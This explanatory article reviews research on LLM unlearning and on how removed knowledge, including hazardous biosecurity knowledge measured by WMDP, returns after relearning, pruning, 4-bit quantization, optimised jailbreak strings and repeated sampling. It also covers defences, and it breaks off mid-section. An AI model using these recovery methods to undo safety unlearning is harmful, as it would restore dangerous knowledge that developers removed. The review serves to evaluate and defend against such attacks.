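# How surveys of language model unlearning report evidence that removed knowledge can be recovered

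## What unlearning promises and how a survey can report its failures

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. In a large language model, this usually means a short extra round of training, though some methods leave the model unchanged and alter its inputs or outputs instead. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand that companies delete their personal data, and since about 2016 engineers and policymakers have looked to unlearning as a way to meet such demands after a model has learned from the data. How far Article 17 applies to models is still in dispute. Later proposals addressed copyright and safety by using unlearning to remove a series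 of novels, or knowledge useful for building a weapon.

The usual formulation divides the training data in two. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set holds the data on which performance should stay. The ideal outcome is the retrained reference, a model that the developer trains from scratch without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the task as a minimisation. If $p^*$ is the distribution of answers from the reference and $p_u$ the distribution after unlearning, the aim is to find

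$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of distributions that the method can reach. The formula compares answers only. A later survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, holds "exact" unlearning to a stricter standard, under which the weights themselves (the numbers that training adjusts) must follow the same distribution as the weights of retrained models.

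Training the reference would settle the matter, but it takes too much computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) report that pretraining Llama2-7b, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their unlearning method took about one. Thousands of people may request deletion, and each request requires retraining unless the company batches them. Outside auditors generally cannot train the reference because developers keep their training data private, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. For some requests, the forget set also has no clear boundary. Bogen and colleagues give the example of "How to synthesize a toxic molecule", which, unlike one person's records, is a pattern that runs through too many documents to list.

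### Three common methods

Gradient ascent is the simplest substitute for retraining. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Writing $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to text $y$ after prompt $x$, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

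The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simple classifier that the push stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted text, so the weights keep moving and take unrelated abilities with them. In their experiments on language models usefulness soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish. Their own method, NPO, compares the current probability with that of the original model, $\pi_{ref}$:

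$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards 0 as the probability of the text falls, so text that the model no longer predicts barely changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. Developers often add another term to either loss, such as the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

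RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next. In the notation of Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\|h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\|h_\theta(x_R) - h_{frozen}(x_R)\|^2.$$

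Here $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ is its scale. The left-hand term pushes activations on forget texts $x_F$ towards the random vector, and the right-hand term keeps activations on retain texts $x_R$ close to the original model's. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the forbidden topic comes up, and the model answers wrongly or nonsensically, but neither term measures whether the knowledge has left the weights.

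### What the benchmarks measure

In Who's Harry Potter, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a single model, Llama2-7b, to continue passages of the novels as a model ignorant of them might, with "Mystic Academy" in place of "Hogwarts". They then gave it 300 prompts designed to elicit knowledge of the books and scored its completions for familiarity with them. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 in 120 training steps, while results on general tests changed little (HellaSwag, for example, went from 0.577 to 0.557).

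*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on invented authors instead of real books. The researchers used GPT-4 to make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a model on all of them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these authors exist nowhere else, producing the retrained reference takes only another fine-tuning run. "Forget quality" statistically compares the unlearned model with this reference, using the probability each model assigns to wrong answers relative to right ones. "Model utility" averages several scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

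*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) returns to real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and also compares results with a retrained model. It tests whether the unlearned model repeats passages word for word, answers questions about them, or reveals that they were in its training data. The other three criteria, which concern the company running the model, are whether the model keeps its abilities, handles large forget sets and holds up under successive removal requests.

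WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option multiple-choice questions (4,157 in its first version). It has no retrained reference model, so the score from guessing, 25%, stands in for ignorance. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.5 points. Their method, CUT, was a forerunner of RMU that steered activations from "expert" towards "novice" rather than in the random direction that RMU uses.

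None of the baseline methods on TOFU forgot effectively, and only one of the eight algorithms on MUSE avoided serious privacy leaks. Recovery is a different kind of failure, in which a model passes the test and the knowledge later comes back. A survey can report poor benchmark scores frankly and still leave its readers unaware of recovery, especially since published scores rarely include it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), a paper on unlearning and compression, describes a default protocol that still tests a model's behaviour at full numerical precision, immediately after unlearning.

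### Removal and suppression

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses and checks the result with 100 four-choice questions, 65 of which the original model answers correctly. The developer might retrain the model without any virology, so that it has to guess and gets about 25 right. Or the developer might keep the original model and add a component that replaces its answer with a random letter whenever a question mentions a virus. That model also gets about 25 right, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish it from the retrained one. But if someone removes the component, the patched model gets 65 right again, while the retrained model still has to guess.

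In this example, retraining removes the knowledge from the model, whereas the patch suppresses it, leaving it in the model but unexpressed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a real pair of this kind in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs almost coincided. This was close to perfect unlearning by the output-matching formula, yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

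Removal has limits too. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man from the training data and still get a model that draws something very like him, because models generalise. They treat removal and suppression as separate goals with separate legal uses. A filter on a model's answers may not satisfy a person who wants their records removed from the model, but suppression might be enough to keep weapons advice from the public, provided that nobody can easily undo it.

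### Five routes of recovery

Researchers have brought back supposedly unlearned knowledge by five main routes.

- Relearning is brief fine-tuning of the unlearned model, on forget data, related data or unrelated data, to see whether the knowledge returns.
- Jailbreaks are prompts that get past the unlearning, among them strings of odd tokens that a computer has optimised for the purpose.
- Probing reads the knowledge from the model's activations, usually with a small classifier, while the model's own answers remain wrong.
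- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, such as 4 bits, to save memory. It can cancel an unlearning update when a weight's old and new values round to the same number, as *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains.
- In-context reintroduction puts information about the topic into the prompt, so that the model can use it again.

Probing requires access to the model's internals and relearning requires some way to train it, while a jailbreak may need only a chat window. Quantization doesn't require an attacker, since an operator who quantizes a model to save memory can recover the knowledge by accident. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that in-context reintroduction defeats even exact unlearning, so its success is evidence against unlearning as a safeguard but not evidence that the knowledge stayed in the weights.

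### What to ask of a survey

Qiu and colleagues review more than 180 papers on language model unlearning published since 2021. Most people outside the field will read less than a tenth of these and will rely on surveys to choose a method, pick a benchmark or find out whether unlearning works. Qiu and colleagues encourage this use by offering "actionable guidance" on benchmarks and arranging methods so that readers can select among them. Ren and colleagues hope to guide policy decisions as well as research. Bogen and colleagues, who write partly for lawyers and policymakers, describe the methods only briefly and refer readers to existing surveys for the rest. Readers who depend on a survey's table of scores need the survey to explain what those scores do not establish. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), itself a survey, states that because retraining is infeasible, current evaluations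 rely on proxy measures and do not verify that the internal knowledge is gone.

The comparison that follows uses five questions to assess how well each of the other surveys does the same job.

1. Which of the five routes does the survey cover? A method that withstands jailbreaks may still fail when an operator compresses the model, so a survey that discusses prompts alone gives a partial picture of the risk.

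2. Does recovery appear in the abstract and conclusion, or only in a subsection? Someone in search of a method may read the abstract, the comparison table and the last page, and nothing else.

3. Does the survey give numbers? "Vulnerable to fine-tuning" could describe a gain of three points or a complete return. The useful figures are the scores before unlearning, after it and after the recovery attempt, such as the 64.4%, 29.9% and 62.4% that Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, quote from earlier work on an RMU model.

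4. Do the survey's ratings and recommendations change as a result? A survey can describe an attack accurately on one page and on another still list the broken method as effective.

5. Does it report evidence against recovery claims? Some tests produce false positives, because they supply or teach the knowledge that they appear to find. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that predates TOFU on questions about some of its invented authors, and accuracy rose on questions about the others, which the model had never had a chance to learn. A survey that collects successful attacks and leaves out such results overstates the case in the other direction.

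The five questions are this reference's own test. The field has no agreed test, and none of the surveys was written to meet this one. Xu and colleagues compare earlier surveys in a table, but its columns cover topics such as evaluation criteria and the handling of removal requests, and none covers recovery. If a survey leaves a gap under any of the five questions, that gap is not evidence of its authors' motives.

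Each survey can be held responsible only for evidence that was public when it was last revised. *Forgetting That Sticks* credits the discovery that 4-bit storage can reverse unlearning to a paper at a 2025 conference, so a survey from 2023 could hardly have reported it. But some evidence was available even to the earliest surveys. In October 2023 Eldan and Russinovich warned that their prompts might miss what a determined adversary could extract, and released their model so that others could try. By January 2024 Maini and colleagues could cite work from the previous year that found traces of Harry Potter in the model. A month later Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, reported that the model passed Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity test but retained latent knowledge of the books comparable to the original model's.

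## Knowledge that returns after fine-tuning or compression

Lynch and colleagues examined a single unlearned model. Between June and October 2024, four other groups tested the methods now in common use, and each recovered knowledge by changing the weights slightly. Three groups used short rounds of fine-tuning, and one of them also deleted a small share of the weights. The fourth stored the weights at lower precision. Recovery through fine-tuning is the hardest to interpret because the fine-tuning itself can teach a model the knowledge it seems to recover, and much of the later work tries to rule that out.

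### Relearning from a little text

Lynch and colleagues had used the first three Harry Potter books for relearning, and these directly answer some of their test questions. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore kept all answers to test questions out of the fine-tuning text. On TOFU, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, forget ten invented authors. They then chose one book by each author, held back every question that mentioned it, and fine-tuned the model on some of the rest. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the others fixed.

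One of the ten fictional writers is credited with "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". Asked to complete the list of books, the original model gave the second title and the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After relearning on questions that named only the first book, the model gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. Since GPT-4 had made up the title, the model almost certainly recovered it from its own weights. More than 70% of such attempts succeeded after light unlearning, and the rate fell as the unlearning went deeper.

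The same paper reports a test on hazardous knowledge. Hu and colleagues had GPT write paragraphs of general background from public articles related to 15 WMDP questions, and fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on them. They then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67 and relearning raised it to 5.2; for NPO the scores were 1 and 5.08. This is weaker evidence than the book titles because the comparison doesn't include a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. A few paragraphs about influenza could improve even that model's graded answers about influenza. After RMU, the model easily regained its multiple-choice answers, but the researchers couldn't get it to complete sentences on the topic again, so RMU held up better than the other methods in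 that respect.

A toy experiment suggests why fine-tuning on neighbouring text is enough to restore removed text. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, unlearned the lists until the pair never appeared, and then fine-tuned on text that stopped at "Anthony". The pair returned in every completion after 17 steps when it had occurred seven times in each list, but never returned when it had occurred once. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but they don't break the association between one token and the next, so "Mark" follows once the model produces "Anthony" again.

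Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used text with even less connection to the answers. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU version, an NPO version they made themselves, and, for comparison, one they trained to refuse hazardous questions using DPO, an ordinary safety-training method. The scores are accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, where guessing gives 25% and the original model gets 64.4%.

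| Treatment | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set texts | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set texts | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set restored about nine tenths of the accuracy that RMU had removed, and two thirds of what NPO had removed. The retain set by construction contains no hazardous material, so ten texts from it can't have taught a model several hundred specialised answers. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by less than two points. After ten texts, the RMU model even scored higher than the model that had only learned to refuse, although RMU is meant to go further than refusal. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered completely.

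The pruning result is the clearest in the table. Łucki and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered for the hazardous texts and for general questions, then set to zero the weights that mattered only for the hazardous texts. These were 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model and 2.0% in the NPO model. Accuracy then rose by at least ten points for every method, so the pruned weights had evidently been blocking the knowledge. The objection that fine-tuning may teach the knowledge again has little force here, because setting weights to zero doesn't teach a model biology.

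### Retraining on facts that give nothing away

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure, then $U$ has removed the fact only if

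$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the answer been 1949, the unlearned weights would look no different on average.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimated it by retraining. They assembled questions whose answers don't help with one another (dates of twentieth-century events, for instance), divided them into five groups of 157, and unlearned all five from Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on four groups, 628 questions in all, and tested it on the fifth. The model couldn't have learned the fifth group from the other four, so any correct answers beyond guessing had to come from what was already in the weights. The original model went through the same retraining as a control:

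$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Each was tuned to lower the model's retain accuracy by no more than 5%. The abstract loosely describes the figure as a share of "pre-unlearning accuracy", but the comparison is with the original model after retraining. The rate also counts lucky guesses, though correcting for them doesn't change the conclusion. If the original model scored 65% after retraining and the unlearned one 57%, the rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have only 32 of the original's 40 points above the 25% expected by chance, or 80%.

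Deeb and Roger got a different result on one dataset, for which they invented names and birth dates, fine-tuned the model on them and then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%, not far above chance. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and so easier to remove, though they tested this on only one dataset. If they are right, TOFU overstates how well some methods work, because its fictional authors exist only in the fine-tuning data. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) make a related distinction between "untraining", which removes particular examples, and unlearning, which removes a whole area of knowledge. They place TOFU closer to untraining and classify WMDP as unlearning.

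### Why 4-bit storage can undo unlearning

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (not the group that devised NPO), write the rule for a block of weights $\mathbf{w}$ in $N$ bits as

$$Q(\mathbf{w}) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|\mathbf{w}|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

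Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With 4-bit quantization, the step $\Delta$ is 0.8/8, or 0.1, so a weight of 0.23 rounds to 0.2. If unlearning has lowered that weight to 0.21, it also rounds to 0.2, and the change is lost. With 8-bit quantization, the step is 0.8/128, or 0.00625, so the old weight rounds to 0.23125 and the new one to 0.2125, which preserves nearly all of the change.

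Some small weight changes survive quantization. A weight that moves from 0.251 to 0.249, for example, crosses the midpoint between two levels, so its 4-bit value drops from 0.3 to 0.2. But if weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of 0.002 crosses a midpoint only one time in fifty, so the quantized unlearned model is almost identical to the quantized original.

Unlearning tends to produce such small changes because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. They add a retain term and keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, very low. For example, MUSE uses a peak rate of $10^{-5}$, one-thirtieth of the peak rate used to pretrain Llama3-8B.

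Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on models fine-tuned on MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books. In one case, gradient ascent with a retain term cut the score for word-for-word recall of the books from 99.8 to 13.0, but storing the model in 4 bits raised it to 75.6. Storing it in 8 bits made little difference. On the news articles, two 4-bit schemes that adjust the rounding to limit errors on sample text did no better than plain rounding. The effects of gradient ascent without a retain term survived 4-bit storage, but only because the method had already reduced every score to zero, including those for knowledge the model should have kept.

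Averaged over the methods with a retain term, 21% of the unwanted knowledge remains at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Later papers are most likely to quote these figures, and the paper's main table roughly supports them. Averaging its two memorisation scores over four methods and both datasets gives 23% and 86%, but the 86% is relative to the quantized original model. Quantization lowers the original model's own scores; its recall score for the books drops from 99.8 to 85.3. Relative to the full-precision original, the quantized unlearned models keep about 62%.

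The baseline for retention should also be the score of a model retrained without the forget set, rather than zero. Zhang and colleagues quantized such reference models too, and these models score above zero on the same tests because a sensible guess shares some words with the right answer. By the same averaging, the references "retain" 38% at full precision and 50% in 4 bits, compared with 86% for the unlearned models in 4 bits. That is still a large recovery, though the rise from 21% to 83% overstates it. At full precision the unlearned models scored below models that never saw the texts, so part of the rise only reverses excessive suppression.

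### When relearning works and compression doesn't

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), a different group from the survey's, tested several ways to recover removed knowledge from Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, and only relearning worked. They first used gradient ascent to carry out 100 removal requests in a row, which lowered the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 0. Accuracy stayed at 0 when the model was stored in 4 bits. Reworded prompts and a jailbreak each raised it to 0.03%, and putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt raised it to 0.01%. Relearning restored it to 78.2%.

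This fits the rounding explanation, since a hundred rounds of unlearning had probably moved the weights too far for 4-bit storage to cancel the change. The model was also barely working. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%, and a clever prompt can't recover much from a model in that state. So the failure of the easier recovery methods here doesn't show that the unlearning was good.

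The effect of relearning depended heavily on the learning rate used for unlearning. After 100 unlearning requests at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, relearning on the forget set raised forget accuracy from 16.8% to 80.8%, slightly above its original level. At ten times that rate, forget accuracy reached only 2.1% after relearning, but retain accuracy was still just 1.8%, so unlearning had destroyed the model along with the targeted knowledge. With RMU at the higher rate, relearning raised forget accuracy from 2.3% to 45.5%, with retain accuracy at 56.8%.

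Recovery depended just as much on the relearning data. Xu and colleagues varied the source and amount of this data in the setting where compression had failed. With a tenth as much text as the forget set contains, forget data restored accuracy to 67.3%, while retain data and unrelated text left it below 0.1%. With the full amount, the three sources restored it to 79.2%, 75.9% and 65.7%, respectively. Łucki and colleagues needed only ten retain-set texts for RMU, perhaps because that model's weights had changed much less from the original.

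Text that is unrelated to the target in topic can still resemble it in sentence structure. *BLUR*, a benchmark for unlearning, grades relearning texts by how closely their topic matches the target. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the same texts by sentence structure. On the Harry Potter task, the texts with the least relevant topic were about as similar to the target in structure as the most relevant ones, and they restored about as much knowledge. The paper attributes most of the apparent advantage of on-topic text to this structural similarity. If that holds generally, a tester who picks off-topic text in the same question-and-answer format as the forget set has picked a stronger attack than they may realise.

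Longer training does not always recover more knowledge. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU test, relearning success fell for every version of the model after 40 steps. Deeb and Roger trained for six epochs (passes through the data) and reported the best result from any of them. Ataee and Triantafillou cite 2026 work by Bakman and colleagues in which a single fine-tuning step brought knowledge back. A test that measures recovery at only one fixed point can therefore miss recovery that occurs earlier or later, and knowledge that does not return under one training recipe may still return under another.

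### The retrained reference as a control

Xu and colleagues did not put a model trained without the forget set through the same fine-tuning, so the return to 65.7% on unrelated text may partly reflect a damaged model regaining its general language ability. Deeb and Roger's control, the original model, doesn't settle this because it only measures how much knowledge there was to recover. A model retrained without the forget set is needed to measure how much the attack itself teaches. On TOFU that amount isn't always negligible, as Feng and colleagues' false positive showed.

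*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) runs every attack on the reference. It uses TOFU and Llama-3.2-3B, and measures extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of a forgotten answer as a prompt to complete the rest. The last column gives the model's usefulness before any attack, and FRP is the paper's own defence.

| Model | Before attack | After retain data | After forget data | After both | Usefulness |
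|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| FRP | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

The reference's score hardly changes, so these attacks add very little new knowledge, and almost all of RMU's jump to 0.755 must come from knowledge that RMU had not removed. Before the attack, RMU had looked better than the reference. Someone who tested it with only retain data or only forget data would have found a modest rise and might have called the method fairly robust.

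WMDP has no reference model retrained without the hazardous data, so Chen and colleagues use the original model for comparison in their WMDP test. The argument that hazardous knowledge stays in the weights therefore depends on experiments in which the attack could not have supplied that knowledge, such as Łucki and colleagues' pruning and Deeb and Roger's tests on questions independent of the fine-tuning data.

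### Defences

Ordinary unlearning looks for weights at which the forget set scores badly, and a short round of fine-tuning can move the model out of that spot. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that trains for the worst case nearby. In its basic form the forgetting part of the problem becomes

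$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_f(\theta + \delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the unlearning loss and $\delta$ any shift of the weights no larger than $\rho$. Forgetting should then hold throughout a small region around the final weights. Fan and colleagues report that this and other smoothing techniques consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE, and helped against jailbreaks. But the formula covers only shifts up to $\rho$, and longer fine-tuning can go beyond that. Chen and colleagues cite the method as a defence, but their main comparison doesn't include it, so their results neither support nor undermine it.

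Some older defences have done badly in later tests. RepNoise fills the model's internal representations of harmful text with noise so that less information remains for fine-tuning to use. Deeb and Roger tried more learning rates and training lengths than usual and recovered as much accuracy from a model treated with RepNoise as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that the developers of TAR, another method designed to resist tampering, had found it vulnerable to low-compute fine-tuning techniques such as LoRA.

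The obvious way to stop quantization from restoring knowledge is to make larger changes to the model during unlearning. Zhang and colleagues did this with a method they call SURE, which raises the learning rate and updates only the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. When they used SURE with gradient ascent on the Harry Potter books, 4-bit storage raised the knowledge score only from 0.3 to 4.8, compared with 2.9 to 33.7 without SURE. But the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell to 0.2 from the original's 33.6. With NPO the damage was milder, and word-for-word recall stayed at zero before and after quantization. The researchers describe the approach as highly sensitive to its settings.

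Xu and colleagues found a more promising case when they combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, forget accuracy on Yi-6B was 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The qualifier is warranted because retain accuracy had dropped by 14 points and the attack used no forget data. In their main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

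Siddiqui and colleagues suggested earlier that unlearning lasts if it moves the weights far enough from the original. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that distance alone does not explain this. An existing pruning method moved the weights of Llama-3.2-3B slightly further than FRP did, yet its extraction strength after the combined attack was 0.443, three times FRP's. They argue that it matters which weights change. Fine-tuning alters a weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so a weight that is active only on forgotten topics does not change when someone fine-tunes on other text. FRP looks for such weights and sets them to zero.

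The argument weakens once the attacker has forget data, which sends signal through those weights again, and FRP's extraction strength does rise further under the combined attack. At 0.147, it is still far below the other methods in the table, though above the reference's 0.082. FRP gives up some usefulness in exchange, scoring 0.499 in the last column against the reference's 0.658. A gentler setting raises usefulness to 0.555, but it also raises extraction strength after the combined attack to 0.195.

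## Knowledge that returns through prompts, internal readings and supplied context

Prompts, repeated questions and probes don't change the model's weights, so retraining can't explain any knowledge they recover. But a prompt can also supply information, and some recovery results look weaker after accounting for this.

### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

When Eldan and Russinovich asked their unlearned model who Harry Potter was, it described him as a British actor, writer and director. Lynch and colleagues compared this model with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on eight tests. Most used a familiarity score, in which GPT-4 gives a completion full credit for a detail unique to the books, a fifth of that for typical themes such as wizards, and none for what could be a lucky guess. Before any attack, the unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original.

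| Test | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stays below the original's, though both models do badly |
| Two jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rises modestly |
| Opening lines or a summary of the books in the prompt | Familiarity rises and the gap to the original narrows |
| Fine-tuning on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the books | With 8,000, familiarity comes close to the original's starting level |
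| Trivia questions | Roughly level with the original |
| Probes of the activations | Level with the original on easy questions, slightly behind on hard ones |
| Telling the original model to feign ignorance | The original's familiarity falls, but stays above the unlearned model's |
| Related topics, such as English mythology | Familiarity falls on four topics out of five |

The trivia result is the most damaging because it took only ordinary questions. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 questions and posed them both with two options and as short-answer questions. They suspect that the familiarity score overstates how much this model forgot, since Eldan and Russinovich had trained it to avoid the vocabulary of the books. Two-option questions avoid this problem because the model only has to answer A or B. On the short-answer questions, the unlearned model scored higher than the original,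 presumably because of noise, since unlearning can't add knowledge of Harry Potter.

The gain from summaries is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the shorter one names Hermione Granger, Ron Weasley, Hogwarts and Lord Voldemort. A model could have raised its familiarity score by copying one of these names into its completion, even if it retained no knowledge of the books.

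None of the eight tests includes a model pretrained without the Harry Potter books. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) tests four unlearning methods with automated prompts and uses such a model, ICLM-7B, as its reference for how well each method removes knowledge of the series. Without that comparison, the trivia scores show that the unlearned model answers about as well as the original, but not how many of those answers a model could guess without training on the books.

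### Prompts found by search

A handwritten jailbreak may fail only because its author chose the wrong wording. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used an automated search to find short strings of tokens that make a forgotten answer more likely when added to a question. They tested the strings on ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with NPO to forget a different target, such as a famous writer. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in order.

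The abstract reports that the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions, but the largest gain reported in the body is 15.25 points. The two figures may describe the same result. In the main experiments, NPO lowered the score on forgotten topics only from 76.9 to 40.3, so a 15-point gain would raise it to about 55. If 55.2% is the total score after the attack, nearly three quarters of the "recovered" knowledge was available without any attack.

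The attack did best when the search could use the test questions themselves, but in that setting the string may encode some of the answers. Yuan and colleagues also tuned strings on different questions about the same target and on questions about other targets. These strings recovered less, but still more than attack questions written by GPT-4. They are better evidence of retained knowledge, because a string tuned on questions about one person can't contain the facts of another's life.

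Strings tuned on the original model worked nearly as well as strings tuned on the unlearned one. A developer who unlearns a publicly available model therefore gains little by keeping the new weights secret. Yuan and colleagues' defence trains the model to forget even when its activations are disturbed. It lowered NPO's score on forgotten topics from 40.3 to 15.5 and roughly halved the gain from attack, but the score on neighbouring topics fell from 75.1 to 63.3.

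Attackers who have only a chat window seem to recover much less. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares attacks on a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with OrthoGrad. Prompts optimised with full access to the model raised accuracy on biology questions from 27.42% to 62.45%. With two attacks that used only the model's replies, accuracy was 24.74%, about the level of guessing. On cybersecurity questions, with a different unlearning method, full access raised accuracy from 27.58% to 38.65%, and the other two attacks again recovered nothing. The paper concludes that unlearned models are relatively safe from attackers without full access, though the simpler attacks do work against some unlearning methods.

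Unlearning methods that resist prompts better also seem to resist fine-tuning better. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods on WMDP and found that robustness to jailbreaks is more closely aligned with robustness to relearning on forget data than with robustness to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. The correspondence isn't complete, since in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* a jailbreak recovered almost nothing from a model that regained everything after relearning.

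### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks score one answer per question, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead, so less likely tokens sometimes appear. If a forgotten answer has a 1% chance of appearing in each reply, a single test will probably miss it, but someone who asks 128 times has a 72% chance of seeing it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72$).

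Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this into a measure. If $S_j$ is the score of the $j$-th reply, from 0 for no leak to 1 for the full answer, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

which is the expected score of the most revealing reply among $k$. To estimate it they drew 200 replies to each question. Leakage grew with $k$ for nearly every method, but much less when they restricted sampling to the likeliest tokens. They also describe why one unlikely token can be enough: once the model has produced the first token of a sensitive answer, the rest follow with high confidence. This is the same chain that brought back "Mark" after "Anthony" in Hu and colleagues' relearning experiment.

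Their results on TOFU, with unrestricted sampling, include the retrained reference. A reply scores 1 if it implies the correct answer.

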